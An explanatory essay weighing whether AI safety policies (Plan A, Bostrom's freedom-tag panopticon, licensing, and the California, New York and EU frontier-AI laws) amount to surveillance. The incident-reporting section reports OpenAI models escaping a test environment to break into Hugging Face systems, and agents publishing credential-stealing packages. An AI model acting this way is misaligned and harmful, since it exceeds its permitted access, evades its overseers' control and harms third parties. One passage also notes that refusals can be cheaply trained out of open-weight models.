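# Do AI Safety Proposals Lead to Surveillance and Centralized Control?

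## What do critics mean when they say AI safety leads to surveillance?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario which recommends that the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips to delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040. Several critics called this plan, known as Plan A, an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who had worked on the plan, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that its chip rules resembled those already governing factories that make Xanax.

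Critics made this charge before Plan A, and it covers much more than chips. AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems. People in the field worry that users could turn to AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that AI systems might escape their developers' control. Much of the field is laboratory work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and few critics object to that. They object to the policies that some safety advocates have based on it: licenses for developing the most capable models, records of where AI chips are and who buys them, monitoring of what users ask, and international limits on computing power. They think these policies reflect the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 argument that a sufficiently destructive technology might justify watching everyone.

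### Compute, chips and open weights

Most of the proposals target compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. CNAS (2025), a report on AI diplomacy from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes compute as specialized chips housed in massive data centers. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The difference matters for privacy because rules on training concern the models a company builds, while rules on inference can cover the questions people ask them.

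The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word fragments would thus take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, training the model would take about 190 years on one H100 or about a week on ten thousand, though it would take longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. Training at this scale therefore happens in a small number of very large buildings, which is why regulators can consider supervising it.

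AI chips differ from the chips in phones and laptops. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so a device that costs less is unlikely to contain one. Hundreds of small chips are not equivalent to a big one, because each has too little memory and the delays in passing data between them waste most of their nominal computing power.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer cannot see users' questions, withdraw the model or stop users from altering it. Safety advocates dislike that users can alter it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a policy specialist at Google DeepMind, points out that training the refusals out of a finished model takes far less compute than building an unrestricted model from scratch. But running an open-weight model on one's own machine is also about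 the surest way to keep anyone else from reading one's questions.

### Three claims inside one charge

When critics say an AI safety proposal leads to a "surveillance state," they may mean that it monitors people as written, that it will have to expand until it does, or that it creates a power that a government or company could later use for other purposes. One of these claims can be true of a proposal when the others are false, and each needs different evidence. The first depends on the wording of the bill, which sets out who must report what to whom. The second depends largely on engineering, and the third on how similar powers have been used and what checks limit them.

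According to Alexander, Plan A as written would register and inspect the factories that make AI chips, the companies that buy them, and the data centers that house them. Most people don't fall into any of these groups. But his comparison with medicines supports him less than he suggests, because the American rules for controlled substances create records of individuals. A pharmacy enters each sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can open. If chip rules stopped at the factory and the data center, they would be milder than the drug rules he uses to defend them.

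*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan's verification measures would reach beyond factories, because optical taps in data centers would make AI traffic available to governments as plain text. The plan anticipates that most of the economy will run on AI, so on this critic's account, a government that could read inference could read nearly everything. The plan's reply to Krier defends the taps as a way to let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see.

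The two sides disagree about which rules count as surveillance. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander concedes that this is a real loss of freedom but says it has nothing to do with surveillance, since no one would search private computers for old models. His opponent considers the ban part of the surveillance problem because, without new open models, people who want advanced AI can get it only from the data centers with the taps. Both descriptions of the ban are accurate, but the opponent's conclusion follows only if the taps expose what individual users write, which depends on how the equipment is designed.

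*AI doomers will doom us*, an undated essay on the technologist Vivek Haldar's website, makes the expansion claim bluntly. It argues that someone could train a dangerous AI on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, so the authorities would have to police all computation. They would have to eliminate encryption, monitor every chip factory, and eventually look for suspicious electricity use to find hidden factories. Each step depends on whether a developer could build a dangerous model with the hardware that the previous rule missed.

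In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in a heading that no one was really proposing a global surveillance state. A reader replied with a tweet by someone working in AI policy, who saw no plausible solution for the world after human-level AI without global surveillance or globally centralized power. Mowshowitz had also cited a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit as evidence that governments could verify training runs without invading privacy, but the reader noted that Shavit presented it as a list of open problems, not a finished system. The reader argued that monitoring data centers alone would fail if researchers learned to train models over ordinary internet connections, even at some loss of efficiency, and that the monitoring would then become more invasive. The reader also did not expect a government to choose a privacy-preserving version even if one worked.

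Three years later, training over the internet exists on a small scale. According to Alexander, the largest successful run reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and it used AI chips in several locations, not laptops. So the reader's condition has not been met. The reasoning still has force, and Plan A accepts part of it. It says that if production of consumer hardware looked set to reach about twice its current level, it might become necessary to cap production or to redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

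Critics may object to a rule that never touches a private person because of what others could do with the tools used to enforce it. This is Krier's main worry. He argues that the horrors of the past came more often through the state than through commerce, and that network taps (devices that copy the data passing between machines in a data center) and the ability to shut down 90 percent of training compute would give governments tools for repression. He thinks the plan's verification regime would catch a country that broke the agreement but would not prevent a government from abusing it. The reader of 2023 had a longer-term worry that a government that decides which AI models may exist controls access to what could become the most important resource on earth.

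Plan A answers that the American government already has such powers. The president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model's release with export controls, and officials can look inside data centers. One commenter on that reply objected that using these powers uses up an administration's political capital, and that it may lose in court. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A power that officials must invoke, justify and defend before a judge is weaker than equipment already in place, and Plan A's answer does not address that difference. Plan A argues more convincingly that secrecy helps abuse and that its proposals would make more of the government's decisions public.

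Another concern is whether the privacy safeguards would last. Plan A includes some zero data retention, meaning that AI providers do not store users' prompts and answers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that the plan has elaborate mechanisms to keep either superpower from leaving the agreement but nothing comparable to enforce this promise, so a government could drop the privacy protection and keep the rest of the plan. One of Plan A's authors agreed in a reply, but asked whether the same objection applies equally to every other plan.

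### Who makes the charge, and what they stand to lose

Libertarian technologists make this criticism most loudly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the technologist and author Ramez Naam, who says the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments (which protect speech and forbid unreasonable searches) and calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". Naam does favor third-party audits of AI companies, and he says evidence of a fast, uncontrolled takeoff would change his mind. Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, hardly mentions surveillance. He objects to large sacrifices of property rights and to giving new institutions power before anyone has a clear view of the risks and solutions.

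Other writers in this tradition fear police use of AI far more than rules for AI companies. *AI Alignment and Future Threats*, an essay first published in *Discourse* magazine in 2023, argues that AI safety should begin by constraining the state, citing warrantless drone flights over homes, FBI requests to remove social media posts, and the Canadian government's freezing of protesters' bank accounts. In *Debate: Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ronald Bailey argues for regulation because of government use of facial recognition. Dislike of surveillance can thus lead people to support AI rules, provided the rules bind governments.

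Open-source developers have a more practical concern: they want to run and modify software on their own machines without asking permission. A Linux user who replied to Alexander was most frightened by his suggestion that manufacturers might alter consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander considered this the mild option because it would spare everybody a tax or a license, but the Linux user saw it as a restriction on their own computer. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is uneasy about large AI companies that campaign against open models. But he gives Plan A credit for requiring developers to publish their research, and he thinks critics overlook how much more power some kinds of "pause button" concentrate than others.

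Digital-rights organizations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), have opposed government access to private communications and personal records for decades. That work bears directly on rules about prompts, customer identity and stored data, but much less on inspections of chip factories. Naam uses their vocabulary when he appeals to the Fourth Amendment, but neither he nor Krier speaks for them.

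Krier works on policy at an AI company, so he has an obvious interest in the debate. Plan A says its proposals would dramatically cut AI companies' profits, at least in the short run, and Krier jokes about being "an evil lab employee". But his worry about the state predates the plan. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that human-level AI could push a country toward a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls its citizens. It gives equal weight to a warning that a company lobbyist would be unlikely to make, that a country could end up with an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private actors whom AI has made powerful.

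Chip makers are concerned about sales. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how US policy had already come to treat chips as a chokepoint for slowing China. Plan A would add factory inspections and require government permission for resale. Alexander guesses that prices would rise by a few percent and that the industry would move from about average to about the 95th percentile among American industries in how irritating its regulation is. Plan A predicts that Nvidia would keep making large profits. A chip maker that warns of surveillance may well be right about the engineering, which it knows better than its regulators do, but it is also defending its revenue.

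Buterin attributes the whole dispute to a disagreement about the technology. He writes that he would side with the detractors if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would stand closer to the plan if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, but he does not know which to expect. Mowshowitz agrees, and finds that the people who equate controls on compute with dictatorship are mostly those who do not expect superintelligence soon. That explains Naam's position fairly well, but not the argument in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which gets stronger as AI gets more capable. If people come to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns with AI, then whoever can read the inference can read all of that work.

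## Does the vulnerable world argument call for mass surveillance?

The philosophical argument that critics see behind AI safety policy comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put back a ball it has drawn.

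Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough. A government could not have kept the method secret for long, because physics students would have rediscovered it. The government also could not have removed all the glass and metal from the economy. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

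### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

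The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

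He describes four kinds of vulnerability. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it, as with the easy bomb. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, as the superpowers would have had in the Cold War if a first strike could have destroyed the other side's missiles. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. His example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one. Type-0 is an unforeseen accident, such as a physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

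Only the easy bomb gives governments a strong reason to watch private individuals, and much of the worry about AI concerns other dangers. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as an example of Type-2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone less careful. Monitoring the public would not help with that. He also suggests that stronger domestic control could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. AI is more like the easy bomb if a model can help a lone user build something like a pathogen.

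### Four responses and the freedom tag

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. Governments could restrict technological development, change people's motives, police individuals so well that nobody can carry out a destructive act, or set up global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because it would require ending nearly all invention everywhere, and he would consider the resulting stagnation a catastrophe in itself. He does favor holding back particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective ones. But if defense remains much harder than attack, this only delays the danger.

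Part of his case against relying on changed motives is his estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easy-to-use weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one attacker, hundreds, or many thousands to devastate civilization with a new technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a group shrinks it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the plausible range covers three to six orders of magnitude, that reduction makes a difference in only 5 to 10 percent of cases.

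That leaves policing and global governance, and some technologies would require both. If one engineered pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom writes that such a country, even a well-run one with a constitutional right to privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The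 system automatically blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. He says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 percent of global output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1 percent of output adjusted for differences in local prices and slightly above 1 percent at market exchange rates. He assumes the $140 price rather than estimating what a tag would cost. He adds that at that price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

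Bostrom also lists the dangers. Despots could use mass surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. People who believed that everything they said was on the record might become guarded and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. If its rulers adopted a harmful ideology, they might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. A world government might also seem less legitimate than a national one and drift further from the public interest. Bostrom considers keeping a surveillance system on standby, because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, but even that would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism".

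### A reason for surveillance or a recommendation of it?

Bostrom concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. He says he has not settled whether these things would be desirable overall. As first practical steps, he suggests much narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous biological materials.

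He also says that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That seems to overstate the case for surveillance. The hypothesis would be true even if the only black ball were an irresistible incentive to strike first, and freedom tags would be useless against that. The case for watching everyone depends on the probability of a narrower outcome, that humanity will discover a weapon that almost anyone can make and that governments cannot control by restricting its ingredients.

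Many people have nonetheless read the paper as a proposal. When Bostrom presented it at the TED conference in 2019, the news site Futurism reported him as arguing that mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity from its own technology. The same article quoted him telling the audience that surveillance and global governance carried "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers on existential risk, criticized Bostrom's paper in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They thought the study of existential risk relied too heavily on the values of a small and unrepresentative group, and they saw little evidence that draconian policies were necessary or effective. They wanted more democratic ways of deciding which risks to accept. Some readers replied that this was unfair because Bostrom had put forward a hypothesis and discussed the dangers of acting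 on it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, likewise thinks Bostrom clearly means his measures to be proportionate to the threat.

Bostrom's critics answered that the argument should be judged by how people will use it. He had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications on the first page, and had made turnkey totalitarianism central to interviews for a general audience. His 2021 essay with Matthew van der Merwe in the magazine *Aeon* ended by telling readers who could influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilize civilization.

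Bostrom's defenders are right about what the paper says. But he also says that he will discuss "almost nothing" of the potential downsides because they are already well known, and an official who read only the box would learn much more about why surveillance might be needed than about what it might do. Bostrom also expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If he is right, Cremer and Kemp's remedy of putting the question to voters would not prevent a panopticon.

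### If very few people want mass destruction

A common objection is that hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people. Bostrom agrees, but thinks that more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He offers no data for this figure, but points out that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and that hackers have shut down city services for ransom. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than hack a city.

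A formula makes the objection easier to assess. Suppose N people are able to cause a disaster, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of disasters in the year. The total risk therefore depends almost entirely on Np.

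| People able to cause a disaster (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Expected disasters a year (Np) | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 | practically 100% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 8 | 99.97% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Bostrom's one in a million is the share of people with the motive to attack, not each person's yearly chance of attacking. If each of those people acted only once in fifty years, there would still be about 160 attacks a year in a world of 8 billion capable people. So if everyone had the means, the rarity of the motive would give almost no protection. To keep the yearly risk of an attack at 1 percent, each person's yearly chance of attacking would have to be about one in 800 billion.

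The same calculation applies to police who try to intercept individuals. With 8,000 attempts a year, a force that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. To bring the risk down to 1 percent, it could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. No police force is close to that reliable, which is why Bostrom has to imagine everyone wearing a camera around their neck. If police locked up a hundred innocent people for each plotter, they would imprison 800,000 innocent people in the first year.

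Reducing N works much better. If an attack requires equipment or materials that only 10,000 people can get, the risk falls to about 1 percent a year without anyone watching the rest of the population. That still adds up to roughly 40 percent over fifty years, so the 10,000 need supervision. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But governments can screen 10,000 people in ways that they cannot screen 8 billion, and these people know when they take the job that they will be checked.

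Bostrom proposes a bottleneck of this kind for biology. A small number of closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so that not everyone could buy a synthesis machine. The companies would have to know their customers, but the rule would not apply to people who never ordered DNA. He also explains that this approach fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as the glass, metal and batteries are in the easy-bomb story.

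The formula treats attackers' chances as independent, but attackers imitate one another, and Bostrom expects one spectacular attack to make others more likely. It also leaves out the difficulty of assembling a team, which some weapons require. A loner who wants to destroy a city may not find four skilled people to help. This lowers the risk a great deal, so Bostrom doubts that a bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build would make the world vulnerable. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

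### Defenses and milder measures

Maxwell Tabarrok, whose objections to Plan A appeared in the previous section, thinks Bostrom underrates the defenses that new knowledge provides. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, could make an engineered virus much less deadly. The physicist David Deutsch similarly holds that a civilization's best protection against unforeseen dangers is to create knowledge and wealth quickly. Tabarrok argues that if every dangerous technology has an antidote, faster progress shortens the time when people have the weapon but not the defense. Regulators who try to hold back dangerous inventions will delay some antidotes by mistake. They may also restrain the wrong people, since a ban on laser enrichment would stop companies that want to make reactor fuel but probably not North Korea.

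Critics of this view reply that inventing a defense is not the same as deploying it. A vaccine has to reach people nearly everywhere to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once, in one place. Tabarrok accepts that costs matter, and says that a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. But then much depends on which is cheaper, and nobody can know that about a technology that does not exist yet. His own arithmetic is also less reassuring than his conclusion. From the hundreds of millions of patents and scientific papers so far, he infers that the risk per invention must be tiny. But he calculates that if the world were producing 3 billion inventions a year by 2200, even a risk that small could leave only a 12 percent chance of surviving a single year.

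Bostrom could also reply that the objection doesn't apply to his argument, since he defines a black ball as a technology that devastates civilization by default. A pathogen that vaccines can contain would not qualify. This definition makes his argument harder to refute, but it leaves open whether any such technology exists. Tabarrok's objection does apply to anyone who treats every dangerous technology as a black ball. Vitalik Buterin has turned an idea similar to Tabarrok's into a program of defensive technology.

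Ćirković proposes two measures that he thinks governments should try before any panopticon. The first is to map possible technologies and their dependencies in advance, like the tree of inventions in a strategy game, so that researchers can identify the black balls and avoid them. He compares this to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who needs to understand broadly how the parts work together but doesn't need a full description of each one. He admits that the map would be very complex, but replies that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, which is weak evidence that anyone could draw this map. A detailed guide to the most dangerous possible inventions would also help the people it was meant to stop, a problem he does not discuss.

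Ćirković's second measure is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He thinks totalitarianism creates many of them, and he names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. He fears that surveillance could start a vicious circle in which creeping repression radicalizes more people and so makes the world more dangerous.

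In terms of the formula, he is saying that policing could raise p. If surveillance stopped 90 percent of attacks but made people ten times as likely to attempt one, the risk would be no lower than before. His evidence for the effect is a novel and some general scholarship on totalitarian movements, so we can't tell how large it would be. Deradicalization is also a weak remedy if everyone has the means of destruction, because halving p from one in a million would still leave 4,000 expected attacks a year. It helps much more when the number of capable people is already small, because halving p then cuts the risk nearly in half.

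### Surveillance as a catastrophe of its own

The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in 2008, in a chapter on totalitarianism for Bostrom and Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that a world government meant to prevent catastrophes could be worse than the catastrophes. Caplan observed that the worst totalitarian regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died, partly because their successors could see that freer countries were doing better. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries for comparison, and better surveillance would make it easier to find dissenters before they could organize. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

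Tabarrok adds that a world state would want dangerous technologies for itself, to stay ahead of anyone who might resist it. He also notes that governments carried out many of the deadliest events in history inside their own borders. Bostrom does suggest that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal. He also says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would suffice.

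Bostrom replies that a system could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it, and could show officials only the information they needed. He adds that even if some added risk of totalitarianism remained, it might be worth accepting to prevent a greater disaster. Other defenders of the argument say that the surveillance could last only through a dangerous period. But none of them explains how to make a government with this much power give it up, and Bostrom quotes a warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle. His second reply is sound in principle, but it requires weighing two probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Caplan's objection is therefore strongest against a general system built to guard against unknown inventions. It is much weaker against checks on the buyers of a few dangerous materials, because those checks would be of little use to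 a dictator.

In 2025 Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, applied the same fear to AI. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that people's default answer to every existential risk is a world government, and that for AI this would mean controlling all the computers and logging every keystroke. Thiel, who is a Christian, expects the Antichrist to take power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Douthat asked whether such a ruler would welcome Palantir's tools. The question is awkward for Thiel but doesn't refute his argument, since someone who sells surveillance software can still be right about its dangers.

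A better answer is that countries can control one dangerous thing together without a common government. Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He also admits that decades of effort have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, so treaties of this kind are not a sure solution.

The keystroke logging Thiel describes would make sense only if dangerous AI were like the easy bomb, which anyone could build from parts they already had at home. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of AI chips, so few actors can do it for now, though falling compute requirements could change that. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would immediately make its capabilities available to everyone able to run it.

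## Whom do licensing proposals and frontier AI laws cover?

The AI licenses proposed in 2023 were for companies, not the public, because only a handful of companies could train a frontier model. In the best-known proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models posed three problems for regulators: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread quickly once someone copies or steals the model.

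Anderljung and colleagues described licenses at two stages. A developer would need a deployment license to release a new frontier model widely, as in other high-risk industries. It might also need a development license to train the model, because someone could steal the model before its release. They thought that only the highest-risk activities justified licensing, and that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted.

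Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before release. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, said "we need a licensing regime," according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval rules for AI could work. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then published a framework that would have required licenses for models such as GPT-4 and for models with sensitive uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have had to manage risks, test models before release, control its training data and report harmful incidents. The regulator could have audited any company that applied. Congress did not enact the framework.

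### Would licensed companies have to police their users?

Brian Chau attacked Anderljung's paper in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World. He conceded that a plan aimed at AI and hardware companies "at least doesn't include normal users." He thought it less dangerous than rules about what AI systems may write, which he considered indistinguishable from rules about what people may write. But he worried that regulators could capture the companies and deputize them "to censor or otherwise attack individuals," as he believed had happened with social media, drugs and civil rights law.

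This is plausible, because a company that needs a license to operate has a strong reason to do what the licensing agency wants, even things no statute mentions. Misuse by users is one of the problems Anderljung's paper discusses, and a developer that must show it can prevent misuse may decide to read more of what users write.

None of the license conditions in the Senate framework required a company to identify its users or hand over their conversations. Companies also monitor users without being licensed. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that OpenAI employees were already reviewing alarming conversations and debating whether to call the police. Licensing therefore isn't necessary for the result Chau fears, but regulation could still make it more likely. That depends on what the laws that followed require and what officials ask for outside them.

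### What the laws require

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for developers of the most capable models. None of these laws requires a license to train or release a model. They mostly require companies to write down how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

| Law | Developers with the main duties | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline |
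|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | The European AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds as California | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

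A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100 chips about 12 days at full speed, and the chips would cost $4 billion at $40,000 each. The revenue test counts a developer's affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large company can qualify as a large developer.

New York's law names no companies, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes. Press reports name OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet both of the law's thresholds too, and a few others may, so the total is probably between five and ten. The European compute threshold is a tenth of New York's, and there is no revenue test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by mid-2025. Many came from the same companies, which suggests that perhaps a dozen developers had built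 such models by then.

The EU law also places lighter duties on developers of smaller general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Above the higher threshold, developers must also test their models for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft.

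In California and New York, large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's definition of catastrophic risk, which Bot Mutiny quotes, covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

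Some of New York's requirements apply to companies below the revenue threshold. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must report critical incidents and publish basic information about the model, but only large developers must register with the state. Buying an AI application doesn't by itself bring a business under the law, and the law exempts some university research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

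Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of compliance. These audits give outsiders access to a company's internal records, so their effect on privacy depends on whether the auditors need to see customers' data.

### Do any of these duties reach users?

A company that reports an incident in California must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The state doesn't require a user's name or conversations, but the description could reveal what a user did, for instance if someone had used a model to plan a biological attack. New York exempts its incident reports from public records requests, which protects any personal details in them but also prevents outsiders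 from checking how much the state collects.

The EU comes closer to covering users through its Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists privacy-preserving logging of a model's inputs and outputs as one example of how to look for risks after release. Companies can choose other methods, and the code contains no instruction to send the logs to a regulator. But it officially encourages companies to record what goes into a model, so critics have good reason to watch how companies interpret it.

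So far, the reporting laws seem to require too little reporting to serve their purposes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so it probably would not have covered this incident. The law also requires them to report models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, which is difficult for a developer to judge.

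The EU's reporting requirements are also unclear, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which appears to mean only physical property. The European Commission interprets the reporting duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation does not bind the courts. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report an earlier one, in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

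California's government has responded with Executive Order N-9-26, which directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a broader definition of an incident. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed its own amendments, which would require developers to report near misses, as well as autonomous cyberattacks and thefts of unreleased models even if nobody was hurt. Developers would also have to maintain procedures for detecting incidents and preserve the evidence for five years, and the state could compel them to hand over records.

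These changes would make the law much more useful after another incident like the one at Hugging Face. They would also make the law more likely to affect users' privacy. If an incident began with a user's request, the evidence would presumably include that user's prompts, and a duty to detect incidents gives a company a reason to look for them. The proposals concern severe incidents and do not ask for routine access to conversations. A legislature that adopted them could still easily require companies to remove users' identities from what they send, unless an investigator had a warrant.

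### The customer clause in SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have imposed duties on the operators of large computing clusters, even if they had no part in developing the models. A cluster qualified if it could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s.

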